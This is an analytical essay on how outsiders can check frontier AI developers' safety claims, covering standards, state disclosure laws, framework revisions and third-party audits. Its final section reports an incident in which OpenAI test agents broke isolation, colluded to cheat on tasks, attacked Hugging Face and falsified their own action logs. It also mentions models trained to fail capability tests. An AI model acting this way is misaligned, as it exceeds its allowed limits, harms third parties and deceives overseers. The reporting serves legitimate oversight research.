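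The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for satisfying Article 17 of the AI Act because the two texts differ on what "risk" means and on what a management system is for. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A flaw that hurts people outside the company without hurting the company is a risk under the Act, but whether it is one under a management standard depends more on the objectives the company has set. ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessments do, however, make companies consider other people.

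EN 18286 fixes this mismatch for high-risk systems in Europe. But it is still a management-system standard, so meeting it shows that a developer has the right kind of process and leaves the question about the particular model open.

### Objections to relying on standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The Commission replied that industry has to be involved because the work needs its technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards, and the European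 trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness.

These figures are inconclusive because the Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the committee's membership list omits their employers. An independent consultant may also have clients in the industry. Counting experts does not show who wrote the text, and outsiders cannot find out because JTC 21 does not publish its minutes. The Commission says it must refuse requests for preparatory documents to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

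The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up this point in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the EU's highest court had ruled in favour of public access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on access to minutes and lists of participants. The case record accompanying the European Commission's reply (2026) shows that her inquiry ended in November without a finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) nevertheless called for more openness. The case for this is strong, because standards are partly meant to spare people from relying on a company's word, yet the public currently has to trust the committee that companies did not write the rules to suit themselves.

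Some critics object to private committees deciding these questions at all. PYMNTS's *Governing AI Through Standards* (2025) argues that many duties under the AI Act concern fundamental rights, and that letting private bodies define them raises problems of legitimacy. How often a hiring system may wrongly reject disabled applicants is partly a political question that engineering expertise does not answer. The Commission can reply that it reviews every standard before the standard takes legal effect, and that elected bodies can object afterwards. But it also says it cannot interfere with technical content that matches the law, and the choice of an acceptable error rate may look like technical content.

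Committees that work by consensus are slow, and frontier AI changes faster than most of the products that standards cover. CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with an exceptional fast track. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves time but weakens the stage at which anyone can comment, including people who cannot sit on committees for years. A code of practice is quicker to write, which is a good reason to use one first and then move the parts that work into a standard.

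The most serious difficulty for frontier models is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of their important properties. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The Business Software Alliance warns that governments may favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field has matured. Its members would have to meet any new requirements, so it has an interest in delay, but the warning is reasonable. If a standard had fixed a list of hacking puzzles as the test for dangerous cyber ability, developers could have trained their models to fail those puzzles, and the public would have learned nothing from a model meeting the standard.

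*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which early action may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. Standards bodies can avoid part of this dilemma by first standardising how developers report tests and setting pass marks later. A standard could require every developer to state which version of a model it tested, how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and what score would have changed the release decision. Such a standard would not require agreement on how much danger is acceptable. It would make results easier to compare and give later committees better evidence for choosing a pass mark.

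Critics say that management-system standards reward paperwork, since a company can keep immaculate records of bad decisions. Under the Commission's own checklist, standards should set requirements for products rather than for a company's competence or resources, yet the first AI standard to pass covers how companies organise themselves, because Article 17 requires it. Process standards are still useful where no one can measure a risk well, because it helps to know who accepted the risk and what evidence that person saw. They become misleading when a company presents compliance as proof of a result.

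### How state laws refer to standards

American states have mostly avoided writing technical requirements for frontier models into law. According to Ziosi, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. It requires a large frontier developer to describe in its published framework how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but it does not name a standard that developers must meet. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and the Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers use NIST's voluntary framework as a baseline.

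How much this duty achieves depends on what the developer writes. The developer must follow its own framework, so a specific description is a promise the state can check. If the developer writes "we test safeguards by the method in version 2 of this standard and will not release a model that fails more than 1% of attempts", its test records will show whether it kept that promise. No record could disprove "our approach is informed by leading international standards". Both sentences describe an approach to standards, and a developer that had adopted no standards could arguably comply by explaining why.

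States can also give standards weight in court. The Business Software Alliance objected that the August 2026 text of California's SB 813, a measure on AI auditors, made an audit under an "identified" standard relevant to lawsuits over harm. The text did not say who would identify the standards or how a court should decide which one applied to a particular system. A company could then commission an audit against a standard it chose and offer the result as evidence of care, leaving the judge to decide whether the standard was adequate.

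## Disclosure requirements and what they leave out

Nobody outside a company can check even a precise claim if the company keeps all the evidence. Disclosure laws require developers to share some of it, but how much this helps outsiders check claims depends largely on who receives the evidence.

Suppose a developer makes 200 attempts to get past a new model's safeguards, and 6 succeed. A law could require the developer to publish that figure, to file the test records confidentially with a government agency, or to keep the records in case an investigator asks for them. Publication lets anyone compare the 3% failure rate with the developer's earlier promises and its competitors' results, but readers can't confirm that only 6 attempts succeeded. An agency with the records can recount the successes if its staff know how to read the records, but everyone else has to trust the agency. If the developer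 only has to keep the records, nobody checks the figure unless an investigation begins, though the developer knows that an investigator could later find successes it didn't count.

California, New York and Illinois use all three methods. California's SB 53 came first, after the governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

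### Which developers the state laws cover

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. All three set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations and count any later training towards it. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ on later training has therefore built a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

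The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. New York originally used a computing-power test, but an amendment replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it also means that a start-up with $400 million in revenue could train and release the most powerful model in the world without having to publish any account of the risks. It would have to publish only basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

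An outsider may not be able to tell whether a company is covered, because companies rarely reveal how much computing power they used. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and each state will publish a list of those that file, but a company that wrongly believes it is exempt won't be listed. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could tell if the law applies to a company (AGORA's copy of the enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

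### What developers must publish

A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten topics. Four concern the decision to use a model: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches one, the review of both before release or extensive internal use, and the role of outside assessors. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, responds to serious incidents, manages risks from its own use of its models, and makes sure that staff follow the rules. The last two are how the developer uses recognised standards and when it updates the framework.

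The laws leave the content to the developer. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, which a few general sentences might satisfy. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each topic, which gives the state a better argument against a document with little detail.

When a large developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one, its transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers may redact sensitive material, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

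A visible redaction is more informative than silence because it shows readers that the evidence exists. But the laws require only summaries of the assessments, so a developer could leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything, and the duty to explain redactions would apparently not apply. The omission would break the law if it made the summary materially misleading, but that is hard for readers to judge without knowing what the developer left out.

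| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027 for some duties, 2028 for others |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | Same wording as California |
| Reports to the state on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Much the same as New York |
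| Notable addition | Yearly review of who is covered | State office may add disclosure rules | Machine-readable risk summaries and a yearly outside audit |

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois duties begin, and the statute is confusing on this point. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives a single effective date of 1 January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* postpones the framework and audit requirements to 1 January 2028. The Act gives no separate date for transparency reports or reports on internal use, so these presumably begin in 2027. That would be odd, because a transparency report summarises assessments made under the framework, and Illinois will not require a framework until a year later. In practice, a large developer that complies with California's law will already have a framework.

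### Models that never leave the company

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and letting an outside firm evaluate the model does not count. A company could therefore use a powerful model in-house for a year, to write its software or run its research, without publishing anything about that model.

The state receives more information than the public does. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff who need them, and journalists cannot obtain them under the public records law. Because the duty applies to "any assessment", how much the office receives depends on how often the developer's own framework commits the developer to assess these risks.

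*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the dangers of its internal models if nobody outside can check its reports. But the paper argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. This argument is reasonable for risks that are likely to come to light, but less convincing for a model used only internally, since the people best placed to discover a false statement work for the company. The paper also suggests that developers could base public disclosures on the confidential reports, with sensitive parts removed, which would at least show the public that someone had assessed the model.

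### Europe's approach

The EU's AI Act relies more on filing and record-keeping. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model and what the evaluations found. They must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of its training content. None of the three American laws requires such a summary.

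The Act imposes further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test, so the Act would cover the start-up with $400 million in revenue.

Developers that use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance must give the AI Office their safety framework. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), they must reassess it at least once a year and send the office each update within five business days, with a list of what changed, how and why. A European official can therefore request the test results behind a claim, though the European public depends on the official to do so. An official in California may have only the published summary.

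### How much developers have disclosed

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. It covers more topics than the safety laws do. Because it scores disclosure, a company can score well by disclosing bad news. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports on their main models and the index's researchers prepared reports for six other companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

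*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies revealed least about their training data, computing power and what happened after their models were released. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this was the first edition to update the original criteria, but it also concludes that individual companies had become less open. Meta's score, for example, fell from 60 to 31.

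Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, earning around five times as many points for disclosure about the data, labour and computing power behind their models. This may be because business customers demand more information, as the economics of disclosure would predict. Most of the big frontier developers scored in the middle. The index's researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. The scores predate SB 53 taking effect, so they don't measure the law's effects.

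*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks in which companies set out what they promised to do about catastrophic risks. Its 65 weighted criteria were drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

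Some of the omissions make claims harder to check. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, so they could keep their commitments without taking those steps.

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, whose staff had also helped develop the benchmark behind these scores, and another group might weight the criteria differently. They counted whether a commitment appeared in the framework, without testing its quality or whether anyone followed it. A careless company with a detailed framework could therefore outscore a careful one with a vague framework. The low scores are still convincing as a measure of what outsiders can learn from the frameworks, which are all they have to go on.

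### Promises that change

A developer's claim to have followed its framework also depends on which version the developer means. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and, for the seven developers that had published more than one, compared each version with the next, twelve pairs in all. For each commitment that changed materially, Zhu checked whether someone reading the company's own account of the revision would have learned that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

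Eight of the revisions, containing 392 material changes in total, came with such an account. The accounts did not mention 118 of these changes. For another 134, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but not the actual change or its direction. Readers of the accounts would have missed 118 changes (30%) if these partial mentions count as disclosure, and 252 (64%) otherwise.

Most of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Across all 12 pairs, companies weakened, removed or moved 230 of the 306 commitments that changed (75%). On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of these changes in their accounts, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one revision, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold for AI that speeds up research. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration, while the new one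 referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A model that doubled the pace of research would clearly have met the old description. Under the new one, the company has to decide which historical period to use and how much acceleration is substantial.

A weaker commitment can be an honest correction of one that proved unworkable, and Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything. The percentages are also less certain than they look. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Several language models repeated the coding, but no other person did. When Zhu grouped the changes by framework section, the strict figure fell from 64% to 49%. Even so, anyone who relied on the companies' explanations would have missed a great deal.

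SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days and justify the change, but a justification can explain the overall purpose without listing what changed. On the strict reading, the share of material changes that a reader of the developer's account would miss was 60% for the three revisions finished before the law took effect and 67% for the five finished afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text provides most of this information, and Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for its largest revision, and readers of its account of that revision would have missed 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict reading.

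### Accusations of broken promises

Outsiders have already used published frameworks to accuse developers of breaking them. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI violated the safety policy it had published in August 2025 by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted the discrepancy. SB 53 had only just become law, and the policy was still a voluntary promise.

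A second case arose after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, said that this rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model itself, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously for long periods (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

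So OpenAI explained what its rule meant in the same document where it reported applying it. OpenAI may always have intended that interpretation, and nothing in the public dispute proves otherwise. But a developer that can settle an ambiguity when it releases a model has more freedom than one whose rule was clear beforehand. The Midas Project sees a wider pattern, and Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its examples are weak evidence of how often developers keep their commitments.

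### Two models "below our threshold"

Two companies could both truthfully state in their transparency reports that their model is "below our threshold for cyberattacks" even if one model is far more capable than the other. For example, both might run the same 100 hacking exercises. Company A sets its threshold at 10 exercises solved with an expert's help, and its model solves 6. Company B sets its threshold at 50 solved without help, and its model solves 40, which is four times A's threshold.

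SB 53 requires each company to describe how it defines its thresholds, but companies need not choose the same definition or use the same test exercises. If two companies publish their definitions and scores, a competent reader can see how they differ. The reader cannot make that comparison if one company defines its threshold as "a severe increase in risk", or redacts the number of exercises because an attacker might find that number useful.

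Relative thresholds are harder to compare. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk against what competitors' models could already do. Suppose Company C promises not to release a model significantly more dangerous than those already available. If other companies then release models that solve 60 exercises, C can release one that solves 60 too, even though it might have rejected that model a year earlier under the same framework.

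### Whether comparison and shame are enough

Supporters of disclosure can argue that regulators don't have to decide which threshold is right. Once the definitions are public, researchers can rank them, customers and potential employees can judge them, and the lowest-ranked company has to defend its choice. Companies also can't easily call a commitment impractical when another company has made it. There is some evidence that this works. On average, the reports that companies prepared for the 2024 transparency index revealed new information on about 17 of its 100 indicators, and watchdogs were able to challenge xAI and OpenAI without special powers.

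The later fall in the index's scores suggests that such pressure can fade. Shame also works only on companies that care what their audience thinks, and an audience that wants the most capable model may not mind a lenient threshold. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, and found that the law aligned with them only partially or vaguely. It questions whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risks.

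Whether disclosure is enough depends partly on what the law is for. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for future policy. Even vague frameworks help with this, because lawmakers can see where companies are vague and write the next rule accordingly. But a hospital that wants to know whether B's model could help someone break into its network tomorrow needs more than a vague framework.

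The hospital mainly needs to know how good the tests were. B's testers might have stopped after one afternoon, or given the model worse tools than a real attacker would have. B could answer by publishing its full test records, but it has a legitimate reason to withhold anything that would help an attacker. SB 53 requires B to keep any redacted material for five years, but the redaction clause gives nobody the right to read it. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to show the unredacted versions to an outside auditor.

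## Third-party audits of evidence that cannot be published

Company B could answer the hospital by letting an outsider read its test records in confidence. The outsider would check whether B's testers gave the model enough time and good enough tools, then publish a conclusion that contains nothing an attacker could use. The hospital would need an outsider's help even if B published everything, because few people can tell from thousands of pages of logs whether a hacking test was done well.

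*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. The purpose is to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the organisation and sees information that the public does not.

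Other kinds of check resemble an audit but establish less. The hospital would learn something different from each one about B's claim that its model solved only 40 of 100 hacking exercises.

| Check | What it could establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Whether the model solves about 40 exercises when someone else runs them | Says little about B's other models or its decisions |
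| Certification | Whether B meets a named standard, for example by having a procedure for testing models | The standard may set no limit on danger |
| Internal review | Anything that B's managers let the reviewers examine | The reviewers work for B |
| Third-party audit | Whether the score is right, the tests were hard enough and B followed its own release rules | Depends on the auditor's access, time and skill |

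METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and concluded that it was a low-risk improvement on earlier models. This finding does not establish how well OpenAI manages risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Some companies have internal audit departments that are partly independent of the teams that build products, but Brundage and colleagues do not think that is enough to convince outsiders.

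In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues recommended third-party auditing as a robust alternative to letting developers assess their own claims, and called for a task force to work out how to conduct and fund audits. Brundage worked at OpenAI then and has since moved to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is a far more detailed proposal. Many of its contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain if audits became common, so their estimates of the costs and benefits deserve some caution.

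### What an auditor would examine

Under the proposal, auditors verify particular claims and judge the developer's systems and practices against laws, industry practice and the developer's own policies. They need to do both because a true claim can describe bad practice. If B says that two employees tested its model for one afternoon, the auditor can confirm this from the records and should then report that an afternoon was far too short.

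Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They judge that California's and New York's laws only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour and don't cover harms from relationships. An auditor who checked only compliance with those laws would therefore miss much of what the proposal includes.

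The object of the audit is the whole company, even when the auditor spends most of the time on one model. A correct finding about one part of a company can give a false impression of the rest, and the proposal describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot and finds it well protected, while employees use a more capable model with fewer restrictions.
- The developer changes the settings. The same model may become more dangerous when someone connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter.
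- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still do the work when other software breaks the request into many small steps.
- The company defends the service that customers use but stores the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

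To avoid these mistakes, auditors have to combine evidence about the models, the computing hardware and the company's governance. Hardware records might reveal an undisclosed training run. An auditor can better judge how far to trust a risk assessment by knowing who wrote it and whether a release date depended on it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors could report that they found no serious problems, even though one spent three weeks testing a model remotely and the other spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

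| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with some safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks |
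| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size |
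| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

At AAL-1, an auditor of Company B would run hacking exercises on the model and might find that it solves 60 of them with better tools. The auditor would also check B's account of its safeguards for obvious contradictions. But if B said that it did not have a more capable model, the auditor would have to accept that claim. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

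An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of B's tests, read the logs and interview the people who approved the release. This should expose a company that ran a test five times and reported only the most favorable score. The auditor would also confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, but could still miss a secret project if none of the sampled records mentioned it.

At AAL-3, several auditors would watch the company for years and account for its computing power, so that a large training run would be hard to hide. Someone who tampered with the monitoring equipment might still deceive the auditors. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on arms control and suggest that an AI safety agreement between the United States and China might need it.

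"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends that every frontier developer undergo at least an audit at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), and that those with the most advanced models move up to AAL-2 soon. It judges AAL-3 to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The main difficulty is making sure that the evidence is complete. To conclude that a company has no hidden models, an auditor must know that no important record is missing, yet an engineer can switch off a safeguard in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

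The higher levels also require automatic monitoring of constantly changing systems, and a way for auditors to study a company's most valuable secrets without making them easier to steal. One promising approach uses protected hardware to hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried this, but only on small systems outside normal use. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

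### Why findings need expiry conditions

An auditor's conclusion applies to the models and settings that existed during the audit. If a developer connects its model to a new tool a week later, the conclusion may be wrong while the report is still on the developer's website. Auditors should therefore list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model's version, its safeguard settings and how people access it. When one of these changes materially, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor rechecks it.

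Some audit findings will stay valid for longer than others. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in a model's everyday behaviour. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amended certificate if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

AI developers and auditors have not agreed on how large a change to a system must be before it invalidates an audit finding. If every small update did so, reports would expire too soon to be useful, but a rule that counted only new models would let a developer relax a filter the day after the audit and keep its good report for months.

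### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan. The governor signed it in July 2026.

From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later will have to comply starting 90 days after it first qualifies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can insist on security and confidentiality measures. Developers and auditors may disagree about what is "reasonably" necessary, because a developer could argue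 that the auditor doesn't need its most sensitive logs.

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, assess the developer's internal controls and governance, identify any material deviations from the requirements, and make recommendations.

Suppose B's framework promises two weeks of hacking tests before every release. B releases ten models in a year and tests nine of them for two weeks, but tests the most capable one for only two days. The auditor might conclude that B substantially complied and still report the shortened test as a material deviation. To assess B's internal controls, the auditor would ask who could approve a release without the full tests and whether anyone at B had noticed. A reader who saw only the words "substantially complied" would not learn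 that B cut short the tests of its most capable model.

The law firm Cooley says the audit covers compliance with the whole Act, while another firm, Wilson Sonsini, says it covers the requirements for the frontier AI framework. Under Wilson Sonsini's narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported serious incidents on time. The Illinois General Assembly's text limits frameworks to catastrophic risks, so an audit of a framework would not cover smaller harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

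According to LegiScan's summary, the Act also has rules on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results, and exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed arrangement for audit reports in general. The company's board, its senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could see a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary the auditor has confirmed is fair. Without that confirmation, a company could write a truthful summary that left out the worst finding.

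The Illinois audit will be only as strict as the commitments in the developer's framework. If the framework is full of phrases like "may consider", an auditor could recommend firmer commitments but would still have to find that the developer complied. The audit will be much more useful if the commitments are specific, because outsiders will finally learn whether the developer kept them.

### Investigators inside OpenAI

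An incident in July 2026 gave outsiders an early chance to examine a frontier developer's private records. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

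OpenAI asked METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results and describes in unusual detail what the investigators could and could not check.

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their private reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000, to analyse the material.

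The investigators had deep access in some respects, but they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. They could ask for data from OpenAI's computers but could not search for it themselves. Six days is much less than the months AAL-2 requires, and the investigators did not judge OpenAI's practices against any standard. The exercise was therefore narrower than an audit, though it involved the same problems of access and trust.

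#### What the investigators established

The transcripts and messages let METR reconstruct how the agents organised themselves and why they attacked Hugging Face. Many had received test tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Many were already confident that their own task had no proper solution.

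METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it enough data. The investigators sampled 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity itself.

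The investigators could make that check only because they had complained about earlier data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. An auditor who accepted the original selection would have written a less reliable report and might not have known it.

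Auditors usually worry that the company has altered the records, but here they also had to consider whether the AI agents had. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests. The investigators found no sign of larger falsifications but could not rule them out, since a successful one might leave no trace.

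#### What rested on OpenAI's word

METR relied on OpenAI for several facts it could not confirm. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, that the main model was a research model not intended for release, and that its own researchers could no longer use that model either. METR noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the system they had misused. METR thought this estimate was consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully.

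OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and gave reasons for them. The end date had independent support, because Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July and the transcripts were consistent with this. But the investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May, or their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's plans to prevent another, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR had wanted outsiders to investigate this last kind of question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for research into how an agent's motives arise from its training.

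OpenAI investigated the excluded questions itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company found evidence that training may have encouraged the behaviour, because models were sometimes rewarded after exploiting weaknesses in their environment. The admission is more believable because it is embarrassing, but the explanation that matters most for preventing another incident still came from the developer.

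METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and covers events before and after the attack, while the outside investigators wrote 91 pages about a much shorter period. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the security company CrowdStrike among the outside advisers that OpenAI engaged to validate key findings.

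#### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, although METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR stated on the first page of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about this instead of relying only on OpenAI.

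The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, called the exercise an excellent precedent.

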